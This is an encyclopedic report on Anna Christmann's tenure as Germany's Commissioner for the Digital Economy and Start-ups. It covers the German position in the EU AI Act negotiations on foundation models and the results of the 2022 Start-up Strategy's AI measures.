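# Anna Christmann on AI as Germany's Commissioner for the Digital Economy and Start-ups, 2022 to 2025

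## The office, its powers and the questions in dispute

Anna Christmann (born 1983) is a German politician of Alliance 90/The Greens who sat in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, from 2017 to 2025. From January 2022 she also worked for the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action (BMWK), which her party colleague Robert Habeck led in the government of Chancellor Olaf Scholz. She was its Commissioner for the Digital Economy and Start-ups and its coordinator for the aerospace industry. Her time as Commissioner coincided with the decisive negotiations on the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, and with the government's Start-up Strategy of July 2022.

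### From the inquiry commission to the ministry

According to *Bewerbung* (Christmann 2024), her application for a place on the Green candidate list, Christmann studied political science, mathematics and economics in Heidelberg, completed a doctorate in Switzerland in 2011 and worked in Baden-Württemberg's science ministry from 2013 to 2017. In the Bundestag she served on the committee on education and research and, until 2021, the committee on digital affairs.

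Christmann worked on AI well before she joined the ministry. The same CV lists her as a member, from 2018 to 2020, of the Bundestag's inquiry commission on AI, a temporary body of members of parliament and outside experts. The commission first met on 27 September 2018, and its task was to recommend how society could use AI and limit its risks, according to Wiley Industry News' *Computer scientist at the University of Kaiserslautern in the Enquete Commission* (2018). The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* also lists her, with the computer scientist Hannah Bast as her deputy. A photograph in the Bundestag's archive (2020) shows her on 28 September 2020 on the panel where party groups summed up the results.

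Christmann held two posts at the ministry. The cabinet named her aerospace coordinator on 5 January 2022. Two weeks later, *Bundestag* (Deistler, 2022), a news item for the site Startbase, cited a report in the magazine *Capital* that she would also become start-up commissioner. Neither she nor the ministry had confirmed this at the time. By 9 March she was meeting the ministry's council of founders and investors as start-up commissioner, according to *Fit für Start-ups* (Lexa, 2022).

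### What the Commissioner could and could not do

German law does not define the term "commissioner". *Beauftragte auf Bundesebene* (2024), a survey by the Bundestag's research service, covers 66 such posts. They range from the commissioner for the armed forces, a constitutional post with dozens of staff, to an unpaid adviser to the finance minister. The survey lists five posts for BMWK, all based on cabinet decisions. One is Christmann's aerospace post, which has a small expense allowance but no staff or budget of its own.

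Her start-up post is missing from the survey, probably by oversight, since she still listed it as a current office in December 2024. But the omission fits the post, because she was a commissioner of one ministry rather than of the whole federal government.

Much of the work consisted of meeting people and explaining policy. In April 2022, for instance, Christmann discussed the coalition's digital plans with the economist Irene Bertschek at a public event, according to *Germany Needs More Digital Sovereignty* (2022) by the research institute ZEW. The office's work is easiest to see in November 2023, when the Bundestag's committee on digital affairs questioned her twice on the AI Act. At the first meeting, according to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023), she answered for the ministry on technical standards, copyright and supervision. A member of the right-wing AfD asked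 how many regulatory sandboxes for AI the government was funding, and Christmann replied that the ministry would have to work it out. These sandboxes are supervised settings in which firms may test products that ordinary rules would hinder.

A week later she reported on the AI Safety Summit in Britain, where Habeck had represented Germany with Daniela Brönstrup, head of the ministry's digital department. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023) shows Christmann giving the general position, Brönstrup describing what had happened at the summit, and a justice ministry official covering the legal details of facial recognition. The independent member Joana Cotar asked about the charge that Germany was obstructing the AI Act to protect national champions. Christmann said the government wanted quick agreement and good conditions for European developers, and called this the position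 of the federal government "and no other".

None of this gave her decision-making power. Under the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, the federal government consists of the chancellor and the ministers, so only they vote in cabinet. The federal president signs laws after the chancellor or the responsible minister has countersigned them. In the Council of the EU, where national governments vote on European legislation, the treaty requires a representative at ministerial level who can commit the government. As commissioner, Christmann could give Habeck arguments before a decision and defend the outcome afterwards. The public record contains little evidence of how much she changed his mind on any point.

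Christmann kept her seat in parliament throughout her time as Commissioner, which makes it harder to tell whose view she was giving. The November 2023 minutes list her as a substitute Green member of the committee that was questioning her. The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 71. Sitzung* (2024) shows that in May 2024, while still Commissioner, she was the Greens' rapporteur, the member who handles a motion for her group, on a CDU/CSU motion about AI as a key technology. Her answers in committee mostly gave the government's views, but in her application of December 2024 she wrote as a candidate and gave her own. She gave a key role to combining AI with climate protection, and wanted the Greens to press for energy-efficient data centres and to limit the danger of AI-made disinformation.

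### Which ministry did what

On 8 December 2021 (the date given in a Bundestag paper, 2022), Scholz moved national, European and international digital policy from the economics ministry to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport (BMDV), under Volker Wissing of the liberal FDP. Responsibility for start-ups was the one exception, according to another Bundestag paper. It stayed with the economics ministry, which is why that ministry still had a Commissioner for the digital economy after losing digital policy.

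It also kept a leading role in the AI Act. Benjamin Brake, who headed digital policy at BMDV, told the committee in November 2023 that BMWK and the justice ministry led on the Act, while his own ministry handled AI in the G7 and G20. The labour ministry was also involved. Its official Ana Dujić said that a clause leaving room for national labour law had been in the government's instructions for months. These instructions are the agreed text that German officials use to negotiate in Brussels.

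Even Habeck could not settle the German position alone, because BMWK shared the lead with a ministry that the FDP held. When German coalition partners fail to agree on an EU law, the country usually abstains. In the trilogue, the last stage of negotiating an EU law, the government holding the Council's rotating presidency negotiates with the European Parliament for all the member states. In late 2023 that was Spain, so Germany did not bargain with the Parliament directly.

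### After May 2025

The coalition of CDU, CSU and SPD that succeeded Scholz's had promised to cut the number of federal commissioners by about half, according to the opening of the Bundestag's *Personelle und finanzielle Ausstattung von Bundesbeauftragten sowie Beauftragten und Koordinatorinnen und Koordinatoren*. In May 2025 the federal government abolished the post of aerospace coordinator with immediate effect and gave its work to ordinary ministry units (Bundesregierung, 2025).

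It is less clear what happened to the start-up post. It is not among the offices that the cabinet abolished, and it does not appear in Table.Media's *Beauftragte, Bevollmächtigte und Koordinatoren der Bundesregierung* (2025), which compares old and new office-holders. Neither document names a successor. Gitta Connemann of the CDU became commissioner for small and medium-sized firms that month, according to the digital ministry (BMDS) profile *Gitta Connemann*, but that is a separate, older office, which the Green politician Michael Kellner held in Christmann's time. The cabinet also tightened the rules so that only the cabinet or the chancellor may now appoint a commissioner, unless a statute requires the post.

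Start-up policy itself stayed with the economics ministry, known as the BMWE since 2025. Its new minister, Katherina Reiche, announced a new start-up strategy within weeks of taking office, according to *1 Jahr Bundesregierung* (2026) by the start-up association Startup-Verband.

### The UN advisory body

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed Christmann to his High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. Its 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and served in a personal capacity. Carme Artigas, then Spain's state secretary for digitalisation, and James Manyika of Google co-chaired it. A few weeks later Christmann told the Bundestag committee that the United Nations' strength was that almost every country took part, and that it remained to be seen whether a permanent worldwide process on AI could result.

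The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, appeared in September 2024 with seven recommendations: an international scientific panel on AI, a regular dialogue between governments, an exchange for technical standards, a network to train people, a global fund for countries short of computing power and skills, a common framework for data, and a small AI office in the UN secretariat. The members did not propose a new agency with inspection powers, though they thought governments might need one if the risks grew. The members made these recommendations collectively, without attributing any to an individual. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the dialogue.

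### The AI Act, foundation models and venture capital

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) bases most of its duties on an AI system's purpose. It bans some uses outright, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. With narrow exceptions, it also bans live facial recognition by police in public places. A longer list of uses counts as high-risk, including sorting job applicants, grading exams and judging whether someone should get a loan. Makers of systems for these uses must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep records and allow for human oversight. They must also show before sale, in many cases through their own assessment, that the system meets the requirements. For some other systems, the main duty is transparency, which means telling users that they are talking to a machine and labelling deepfakes. Most remaining software, such as spam filters, faces hardly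 any new duties.

The purpose matters because one technique can serve very different ends. Ronja Kemmer of the CDU gave the committee the example of emotion recognition, which is sensitive when the security services use it, but which a health project in southern Germany was using with autistic children. The final Act also takes purpose into account, banning emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons.

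A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT are the best-known examples. Such a model fits badly into this scheme because its developer cannot know whether a customer will use it to write birthday greetings or to rank job applicants. Lawmakers could regulate only the finished application, treat every foundation model as high-risk, or write separate duties for the model itself.

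EU lawmakers chose to set separate duties for developers of "general-purpose AI models" in the AI Act. Developers must document how they built the model, give information to the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce systemic risks, as defined in the Act. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In a November 2023 paper with France and Italy, Germany had instead favoured codes of conduct over statutory duties.

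That position reflected a worry about where the models were built. Reinhard Brandl of the CSU told the committee that 73 percent of them were in the United States and 15 percent came from China. He thought the better question was how to get more models built in Europe, rather than how to regulate the few that were built there.

Start-ups need money long before they have any revenue, and banks seldom lend to a firm with no profits and little to offer as security. Venture capital investors put money into these young, risky firms in return for a share of ownership. If a fund pays 2 million euros for new shares that make up a fifth of a company, it values the whole company at 10 million euros, including the new money. Many such investments fail, so the fund depends on a few firms growing enormously so that it can sell its shares in them to another company or on the stock exchange. Firms that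 do well raise more money in larger and larger rounds.

Germany has had most trouble with those later rounds. The Bundesregierung (2026) put venture capital in Germany at 7.2 billion euros for 2025 and conceded that too few successful start-ups grow and stay in the country. Startup-Verband called the level of investment low by international standards, in a year with a record number of new start-ups. The Wirtschaftsrat der CDU's *Empfehlungen für die neue Bundesregierung zur Stärkung des Startup-Ökosystems* singled out financing rounds of 100 million euros or more.

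### Two disputes

The first dispute was over how strictly to regulate AI developers. In the debates of November 2023, the socialist party Die Linke wanted all foundation models classed as high-risk, the Greens and the SPD supported regulation but rejected that blanket rule, and the CDU/CSU, the FDP and the AfD warned against over-regulation. The dispute continued after Christmann's term. The Greens, by then in opposition, introduced a motion calling for Germany to implement the Act faster, and the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) dealt with it in June 2026.

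The other dispute was over what the state should do to help German start-ups, including AI firms, grow. Christmann and BMWK promoted the Start-up Strategy, which the digital industry association Bitkom (2022) welcomed. The Wirtschaftsrat der CDU, a business association close to that party, later called for a second Future Fund of 100 billion euros, ten times the size of the existing public fund for growing technology firms. Startup-Verband wanted institutional investors to provide more money and the state to buy from start-ups.

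## Christmann and the government on the AI Act and foundation models

Christmann's best-documented statements on the AI Act come from July and November 2023, when EU lawmakers were still negotiating it, and from April 2025, after it had become law. In 2023 she spoke mostly for the government. In her known statements on foundation models, the most contested part of the Act, she gave only the government's position.

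### What Christmann said in 2023

"We are not planning any national AI regulation in Germany," Christmann said in a July 2023 interview for Table.Media's *AI regulation*. The AI Act would apply directly in every member state, so Germany would need its own law only to name authorities and set procedures.

On 8 November she appeared before the Bundestag's committee on digital affairs. Petra Sitte of Die Linke said the government was looking after the single market very well but fundamental rights, democracy and the environment less well. Christmann replied that the Act centred on products and business because it was a product regulation. According to the Bundestag minutes, she wanted negotiators to finish before the European Parliament's term ended, to provide legal certainty. She thought some of the open points would be better settled in technical standards than in the Act. She treated copyright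 as a separate matter, though she accepted that any solution would need transparency. She preferred to leave supervision to the authorities already responsible for each sector, and to create new ones only if the need became clear.

Christmann's firmest commitment was on facial recognition. The government wanted EU law to ban the live identification of people in public places. It was more flexible about recorded footage. A week later, Christmann explained that police would need a specific reason, such as a particular criminal case, to analyse such footage with AI. Anke Domscheit-Berg of Die Linke replied that this offered little protection, because police could store video of every demonstration, search it the next day for suspects in their database, and still meet that requirement.

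Germany did not get the full ban on live identification. Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the justice ministry told the committee in December that the Council had no majority for it. He said the deal banned live identification in principle, with a few exceptions for serious crimes that require a judge's approval (Bundestag, *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung*, 2023).

On 15 November, Reinhard Brandl of the CSU asked how the government wanted to regulate foundation models. According to the Bundestag minutes, Christmann replied that the Act should distinguish between developing a model and using it, and that the rules for development should concentrate on transparency and basic information. The core of the Act would then cover use. She added that the government and the European Parliament agreed on the need for transparency rules. She did not say whether these would be statutory duties or commitments in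 a code of conduct, a question on which the government and the Parliament would soon disagree.

### The case for codes of conduct

Three days later, on 18 November, Germany, France and Italy circulated their joint paper. France had led the opposition to binding rules, and *Euractiv* had reported on 10 November that the whole Act was at risk. The three governments argued that the risk lies in how AI is applied, not in the technology itself. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they wanted developers to follow a code of conduct and publish a technical data sheet, often called a model card, for each foundation model. The sheet would describe the model, its intended uses and the results of studies on bias. A European body would draw up guidelines.

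There would be no penalties at first. According to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023), they could be introduced after systematic breaches of the code, once the failures had been analysed and their impact assessed.

The strongest argument for this approach, which Bitkom made in support of the joint paper, was that developers cannot prevent every harm in advance if they cannot foresee how customers will use a model. Bitkom added that a model's size is no measure of its risk, and warned that strict rules would drive AI firms and experts abroad. In a written answer to parliament during the negotiations, the government had similarly placed the focus on applications because the risks only materialise there.

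Cost was another argument. Aleph Alpha, the Heidelberg company that was then Germany's best-known developer of language models, warned that compliance would be expensive. A new reporting duty is a far greater burden for a company with a small legal team than for Google. Volker Wissing, the digital minister, had promoted a code of conduct for AI developers in the G7, and he told the committee that only global rules could create equal conditions and control the safety risks.

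Some of the warnings did not apply to the Parliament's proposal. Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP said that classing foundation models as high-risk would end their development in Europe, but he was objecting to a motion by Die Linke. The Parliament wanted separate duties for the models instead.

The joint paper also proposed lighter rules for the largest developers than the CDU/CSU did, although the CDU/CSU regularly accused the government of over-regulation. The Bundestag's *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023) summarises a CDU/CSU motion to apply documentation duties for foundation models only to very large developers. The motion would have spared small German firms while still binding the American companies by statute. The three governments proposed a code for all developers, initially without penalties.

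### The case for statutory duties

The European Parliament wanted the Act itself to impose the duties on all developers of foundation models. Its co-rapporteur Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, said on 15 November that lawmakers might break the deadlock by delegating the issue to a future AI body, but that he did not want this outcome. After the joint paper appeared, a Parliament official told *Euractiv* that it was "a declaration of war".

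The case for binding duties rested partly on enforcement, because under the joint paper a developer could publish an incomplete data sheet without penalty until the omissions became systematic. Germany's data protection authorities came out against self-regulation on 30 November, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Experts also warned the German government in an open letter. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who later chaired an international panel on AI safety, feared that Germany and France were torpedoing the negotiations to protect companies such as Aleph Alpha. Joana Cotar put the same charge to Christmann in the committee.

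The firms that buy access to these models had the better argument, which the German AI Association (2023), representing more than 400 companies, set out in a statement on 30 November. A small company that builds, say, a tool for sorting job applications on top of someone else's model has to meet the Act's high-risk duties, and it may be liable if the tool discriminates. Without good documentation from the model's developer, it can hardly meet those duties or judge its liability. It will then either avoid the technology or buy from a developer rich enough to promise to cover its legal costs. Few European developers could afford such a promise. On this reasoning, light rules for Aleph Alpha might have lost it customers.

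The association therefore looked for a middle way. It agreed with Berlin that the Act should concentrate on high-risk uses and should not force European developers to reveal trade secrets or bear prohibitive costs. But it wanted a short, clearly defined list of minimum duties that developers would owe to the firms building on their models. It opposed sorting models by the computing power used to train them, which it considered impractical and inflexible.

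This position was more workable than the joint paper's because it put the duty on developers, who know how they trained and tested their models. Their customers usually have no way to find out.

### What the final Act chose

Negotiators reached a deal on the Act on 8 December 2023. While they were still negotiating, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker told a Science Media Center briefing (2023) that the Act's prospects were better than anyone had expected two days earlier, and that there seemed to be a compromise on foundation models.

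The compromise sets basic duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk", whose developers must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Until technical standards are ready, developers can use codes of practice to show that they comply.

Franziska Brantner, a Green parliamentary state secretary at BMWK, presented the result to the committee on 13 December. She said that the government had never wanted to keep foundation models out of the Act, and that it had wanted codes of practice for the smaller ones and had got them. She called the result very close to Germany's proposals, though the full text was not yet available. Thomas Jarzombek of the CDU called it the "worst of both worlds" because it permitted some biometric surveillance and subjected foundation models to too much bureaucracy.

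Brantner's account was too generous to the government. In the joint paper, the code of conduct was to replace rules in the Act. In the final law, it is a way to comply with such rules, and the Commission can fine developers who break them. The Parliament won on that question. The government could fairly claim the lighter treatment of smaller models as a success, and it had also wanted criteria that could change with the technology.

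The dividing line is the 10^25 training operations above which the Act presumes systemic risk. A common rule of thumb gives a rough estimate of a model's total:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments in the training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. Aleph Alpha had a model with 70 billion parameters, so each token would require about 420 billion operations. The model would reach the threshold of 10^25 operations after roughly 24 trillion tokens. Training it on one trillion tokens would use only about 4 percent of that amount. A model ten times as large would reach the threshold after 2.4 trillion tokens.

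A German developer of Aleph Alpha's size could thus stay below the threshold unless it trained on an enormous amount of text. That weakens the claim that the Act's heaviest model duties would crush German firms. The SPD member Parsa Marvi pointed out that models were getting smaller and asked whether user numbers might be a better criterion. Brantner replied that other criteria, possibly including user numbers, could count as well. Under the final Act, the Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

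The calculation also leaves out most of the German AI industry. The basic duties for models apply far below 10^25 operations, and the high-risk duties for applications do not depend on computing power. A start-up that uses a small model to screen job applicants can face more work than the company that trained the model. The appliedAI Institute's *Wer nicht wagt, der nicht gewinnt* classified 628 German AI start-ups under the Act and found that the high-risk share was well above the Commission's original assumption.

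One expert at a Science Media Center briefing (2024) considered compliance costs significant but manageable for large companies, and usually also for start-ups building advanced foundation models, because development is already so expensive for them. The expert thought compliance would be a considerable hurdle for small and medium-sized firms, especially in high-risk fields. In November 2023, the government had focused its political effort on the companies best able to bear these costs.

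The German government hesitated again before the final vote. The German AI Association (KI Bundesverband, 2024) reacted with some surprise on 26 January. It disliked parts of the text, especially the definition of AI, but asked whether rejecting it would do more damage. European elections were approaching and a new Commission would follow, so if the Act failed, companies introducing AI could face months of uncertainty. Germany approved the Act a week later.

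### The keynote of April 2025

Christmann made a similar argument about uncertainty in April 2025, in a keynote at DMEA, a digital health fair in Berlin. There were by then calls to reopen the Act, but she said this was "not my personal recommendation", one of the few times she clearly gave her own view of the law. According to DMEA's *Why Europe should stick to its AI Act*, she believed that restarting the debate would bring legal uncertainty for everyone over the next few years.

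She wanted Germany to pass its implementing law and apply the Act pragmatically. Companies would then know the rules, and Europe could sell trustworthy AI as a "special mark of quality". She saw a particular opportunity in health care. Selling AI this way depends on hospitals and other customers preferring products that meet European rules and being willing to pay for them. Otherwise, compliance only adds a cost that competitors elsewhere avoid.

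Christmann also asked for more pragmatism about health data. Germany had introduced electronic patient records for everyone who did not object, and she reported that only three to four percent had opted out. In her view, people share their data once they see a benefit. The low opt-out rate is weaker evidence for this than she suggested, because people who never considered the question were also enrolled.

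She then turned to the planned law on research data. She thought it unwise to treat publicly funded researchers as the "good guys" and privately funded ones with fundamental suspicion. In her view, companies also needed access to research data if Germany wanted a successful health industry. That is a reasonable objection to a rule based only on who pays for the research, but it does not address what companies should owe patients in return or how the state would check what happened to their data.

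### The case for reopening the Act

The cost of compliance was a more immediate concern for founders. Sifted, a news site on European start-ups, reported their worries while the Commission was considering making more of the Act voluntary. Members of the European Parliament replied in a letter that weakening the law would be "dangerous and undemocratic".

A stronger reason for reopening the Act was its overlap with older laws. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a white paper drawing on interviews with companies and other organisations, lists medical devices, machinery and financial services as difficult areas. Smaller firms often struggled to work out which rules applied to a product and how to prove they had followed them all. This uncertainty was already in the law, so leaving the text unchanged would not remove it. It was acute in medicine, where Christmann hoped to establish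 her mark of quality.

The government that took office in May 2025 put more weight on competition. In a speech published in March 2026, the digital ministry warned that if Germany regulated away every risk in advance, others would set the standards and Germany would lose the chance to bring in its own values and build its own products (Bundesregierung, 2026).

### What happened after the keynote

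The EU reopened the Act in November 2025, when the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. The Commission wanted to postpone the high-risk duties, most of which were due in August 2026, until standards and guidance were ready. Under the proposal, the duties would apply by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and by August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. By June 2026 the EU had delayed enforcement of key provisions after complaints from industry, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). An expert at a 2026 briefing by the Science Media Center expected the negotiations to include much discussion of "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in photographs, after a scandal over the chatbot Grok.

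Christmann's prediction was partly right. For months, companies preparing for August 2026 could not be sure which deadline would apply, and those that had prepared early had spent money sooner than necessary. The delay also made it harder to promote Europe's rules as dependable, as Magnus Brunner, the EU commissioner for internal affairs, was still doing in San Francisco in April 2026. Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026) describes his argument that the Act's "guardrails" build trust and that Europe offers the same rules in every member state, while the United States leaves much to individual states.

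But Christmann had warned against restarting the whole debate, and the omnibus was narrower than that, leaving the Act's basic design in place. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told *Axios* that the Act needed no update for AI agents because its existing provisions already covered them. A postponement can also reduce uncertainty if duties would otherwise be enforced before companies have the standards that explain them. Whether this one did so will be clear only when the high-risk rules apply.

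Germany's own delay had little to do with the omnibus. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their supervisory authorities. In *Status Update Germany's national implementation*, Evelyn Grass set out BMWK's plan to meet that deadline. Existing authorities would keep supervising their sectors, as Christmann had wanted in 2023. The Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy networks, would cover the remaining areas and run a central office for coordination and advice.

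Germany missed the deadline. The bill was still a ministry draft in October 2025, when the start-up association commented on it in *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (Startup-Verband, 2025). The Commission had not yet proposed the omnibus by then, so reopening the Act cannot explain the delay. The cabinet adopted its draft in February 2026. The Bundestag debated it on 11 June, more than ten months after the deadline (Hausding, *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026), and parliament passed the law.

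The internet industry association eco welcomed the law's framework but criticised the central office at the Federal Network Agency, which cannot give other authorities instructions. A committee of federal and state officials is supposed to coordinate the authorities but has no binding procedures. Two authorities could therefore interpret the same provision differently, and a start-up selling the same software to hospitals and banks might get two different answers. Euro Security's *AI Regulation* also warned that inconsistent application could stifle new products. Christmann had wanted to avoid this legal uncertainty, which arose from Germany's own division of supervision.

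## What the 2022 Start-up Strategy promised for AI and what was carried out

The Start-up Strategy of July 2022 was the first comprehensive start-up strategy by a German government. It contained about 130 measures, only a few of them on AI, and the government wanted to carry them all out before the end of the parliamentary term. In September 2024 the government counted 81 percent of all measures as done, but progress on the AI measures had been uneven. Two programmes that mostly brought people together had started within months. A voucher scheme that would have required funding for every project was still in preparation in 2023, and a year later the ministry no longer mentioned it in its account of its data measures.

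### How the strategy came about

According to BMWK's *Die Start-up-Strategie der Bundesregierung* (2022), the ministry prepared the strategy with an online consultation, which drew about 80 submissions, and in March 2022 invited experts, the chancellery and other ministries to six workshops. These covered finance, recruitment, employee share ownership, women founders, spin-offs from research, and data, but none was devoted to AI. In the data workshop, participants asked for machine-readable public registers modelled on Britain's Companies House. They also discussed using synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones, to work with sensitive information.

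The cabinet adopted the strategy on 27 July. Its ten fields were finance; recruitment and employee share ownership; simpler and more digital company formation; women founders and diversity; spin-offs from research; start-ups serving the common good; public contracts; access to data; regulatory sandboxes; and "putting start-ups at the centre", which covered networks, advice and help abroad.

Christmann's part in the strategy is hard to establish. Start-ups were her brief, but BMWK did not quote her when it announced the cabinet decision. It quoted Habeck and the finance minister, Christian Lindner of the FDP, who wanted to make Germany a "Republic of Startups". The strategy does not tie any particular AI measure to Christmann, so this section attributes its promises to the government.

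Each ministry was responsible for the strategy's measures in its own area and had to pay for them from its existing budget, so Christmann's office did not control the results.

### Vouchers for AI projects

Many small and medium-sized firms hesitate to start an AI project because they cannot tell whether it will pay off. The government planned to lower that risk with vouchers covering a flat share of the project's cost if the firm worked with a start-up.

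Suppose a toolmaker wants software that spots faulty parts, and a start-up offers to build it for 50,000 euros. A voucher worth 20,000 euros (an invented figure, since the strategy set no rate) would reduce the amount the toolmaker risks to 30,000 euros. The start-up would gain a customer and a reference for its next sale. But such schemes also pay firms that would have bought the software anyway, so the benefit depends on how many firms buy only because of the voucher.

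The strategy classed the vouchers as a priority. In its first progress report, the Bundesregierung (2023) rated them yellow, the middle of three ratings, which meant that officials had made concrete and substantial preparations but the measure was not yet complete or running continuously. A year later, BMWK's *Zweiter Fortschrittsbericht zur Umsetzung der Start-up-Strategie der Bundesregierung* (2024) described progress on several other data measures but did not describe a voucher programme.

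Neither report explains the delay. A lack of money is a plausible reason, because the vouchers needed new spending and the strategy had no budget of its own.

A related promise, to bring AI start-ups and smaller firms together at events and in competitions, was also rated yellow in 2023. To do this, the government relied on Mittelstand-Digital, an existing network of 29 advice centres with more than 60 AI trainers, which was to concentrate on AI and data from 2024. A trainer can help a smaller firm find a suitable start-up, but the firm still bears the whole cost if the project fails.

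### AI in public offices

The government had more success with AI for its own use. It promised to help public offices and technology companies develop and test AI applications together at the GovTech Campus Deutschland, an organisation that connects the two. The campus's programme "AI for Government" was to supply the computing power.

This measure was marked green by September 2023. The programme had started in Heilbronn and Stuttgart with the state of Baden-Württemberg, using a commercial AI data centre that had opened in December 2022. According to the federal government, it had produced F13, a text assistant that summarises documents, drafts official notes and answers research questions with references. A second project was to use AI to check invoices in the scheme that reimburses civil servants for medical costs. The government called the F13 test successful but did not report how much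 time the assistant saved or how many start-ups took part.

A successful test also does not guarantee a contract. Only 31 percent of start-ups tried to win public contracts, according to a figure BMWK took from Bitkom's submission to the consultation. That points to a problem a test programme cannot solve, since a small company may lack the staff for a long tender or the years of accounts a public buyer wants.

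In response, the government planned to reform procurement law and set up a marketplace for innovative products and a central website for tenders. The marketplace and the website opened in December 2022. In 2023 the government expected a draft of the reform that autumn, but in September 2024 the reform was still to come. By then a ministry-backed index showed that start-ups were winning more of the larger public contracts than five years earlier, though still few. They often won on price alone in open tenders, which suggests that many had finished products to sell and did not need a special development programme.

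### An AI centre for start-ups going abroad

The German Accelerator is a publicly supported programme that helps start-ups expand abroad through workshops and contact with experts. The strategy promised it a global competence centre for AI, which would link with AI centres elsewhere. The centre opened around the start of 2023 and gave AI start-ups access to mentors and to the accelerator's AI courses worldwide. The government rated it green in 2023.

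By 2024 the ministry was considering a larger, nationwide initiative called "AI Nation", modelled on start-up incubators in Berlin and Munich. It would come under EXIST, the federal programme for spin-offs from universities and research institutes. The ministry presented it as an addition to the existing centre. The ministry gave no figures for how many start-ups had used the centre or found customers abroad with its help, so the green rating shows only that the service existed.

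### Sandboxes for AI

The government promised to push in Brussels for sandbox rules in the AI Act that suited start-ups, including preferred access, and then to set up AI sandboxes ambitiously in Germany.

The EU half went largely to plan. EU governments agreed their common position on the AI Act in December 2022, and the German government reported that it had got start-up-friendly sandbox rules included. It still rated the measure yellow in 2023 because negotiations with the European Parliament were continuing. The final Act, in force since August 2024, gives start-ups priority access to sandboxes, as well as advice and support. Authorities may not fine a company for breaching the Act in a sandbox if it follows their guidance in good faith. A small firm unsure whether its product is high-risk may value that protection more than the chance to test.

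Germany's influence on the AI Act is harder to judge than the government suggests. The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, already included priority access to sandboxes for start-ups, more than a year before the German government promised in its strategy to work for it.

Progress on AI sandboxes within Germany was slower. In September 2024, BMWK was still examining options for carrying out the AI Act's rules, ten months after Christmann could not tell the Bundestag committee how many AI sandboxes had been funded. By then the Act required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, so the voluntary goal of 2022 had become a legal duty.

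A general sandbox law, the priority measure in this field, was also late. It was meant to set common standards and add "experimentation clauses" to other laws. These clauses let an authority allow temporary exceptions so that a firm can try something new. The government consulted on the law from July to September 2023 and planned to put a bill before the cabinet by the end of 2024. An advice portal was to open in spring 2025. The bill had not reached parliament when the second report appeared, and the breakup of the governing coalition in November 2024 left little time to pass it.

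### Health data and access to data

The strategy's case for better access to data rested on the *Deutscher Startup Monitor*, a survey in which only 38 percent of companies said in 2021 that they had enough data. Access to data matters a great deal for AI. A start-up that wants to detect tumours in scans, for example, needs many scans with reliable diagnoses, and hospitals have little reason to give them to an unknown company.

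In health care, the government promised a legal framework that would make clear when companies could train, test and check algorithms. The measure was marked yellow in 2023, when the government was preparing a law on the use of health data. One aim was to let companies doing research apply for the statutory health insurers' billing data, which is held by a public research data centre. The law took effect on 26 March 2024 and was the clearest legislative result among the AI-related measures. It was in line with Christmann's defence, a year later, of private researchers' access to data.

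The law has limits for AI developers, however. Billing data show which treatments insurers paid for but do not contain the scans themselves, and a diagnosis entered for payment can differ from what a doctor would write for a colleague. The government expected more from the European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for using health data across borders, including for research and product development. EU negotiators had reached a political agreement on it by September 2024.

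Outside health care, the results were mixed:

- The EU's Data Act took effect in January 2024, with most of its rules applying from September 2025. It gives users of connected devices, such as smartwatches, the right to decide who may use the data these generate. A start-up can therefore ask the users for data that only the manufacturer held before.
- A new data institute was to arrange data sharing and try out data trustees, neutral bodies that manage data for others. The Bundestag's budget committee released the money only in May 2023. In September 2024 the institute still did not exist, though two trial projects were running, on energy and on the after-effects of Covid. The government now aimed to found a basic version by mid-2025.
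- The government also promised a legal right to open data from federal authorities. This was yellow in 2023, and the ministry reported no progress on it in its 2024 chapter on data.

In 2024 the ministry added an item that was not in the strategy. With Germany's support, the EU had changed its rules to make it easier for start-ups to use publicly funded supercomputers for AI. This may help a company training its own model more than several of the original measures, but it did not count towards the score.

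### How the government scored itself

The government measured its progress as a percentage. It gave each priority measure two points and every other measure one, and then divided the points for green measures by all the points available:

score = (2 × priority measures done + other measures done) ÷ (2 × all priority measures + all other measures)

Because a priority measure counts double, the score can be higher or lower than the plain share of measures done. In a strategy with one priority measure and two ordinary ones, completing only the priority measure earns two of four points, or 50 percent, although only one measure in three, or 33 percent, is done. Completing only the two ordinary measures also earns 50 percent, although the plain share is 67 percent.

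In 2023 the government announced that "more than 40 percent" of the measures were done. The table in the first report marks 32 of 76 priority measures and 28 of 51 others as green. With priority measures counted double, that gives 92 of 203 points, or 45 percent. Without the weighting it would have been 47 percent, because the government had completed a larger share of the non-priority measures.

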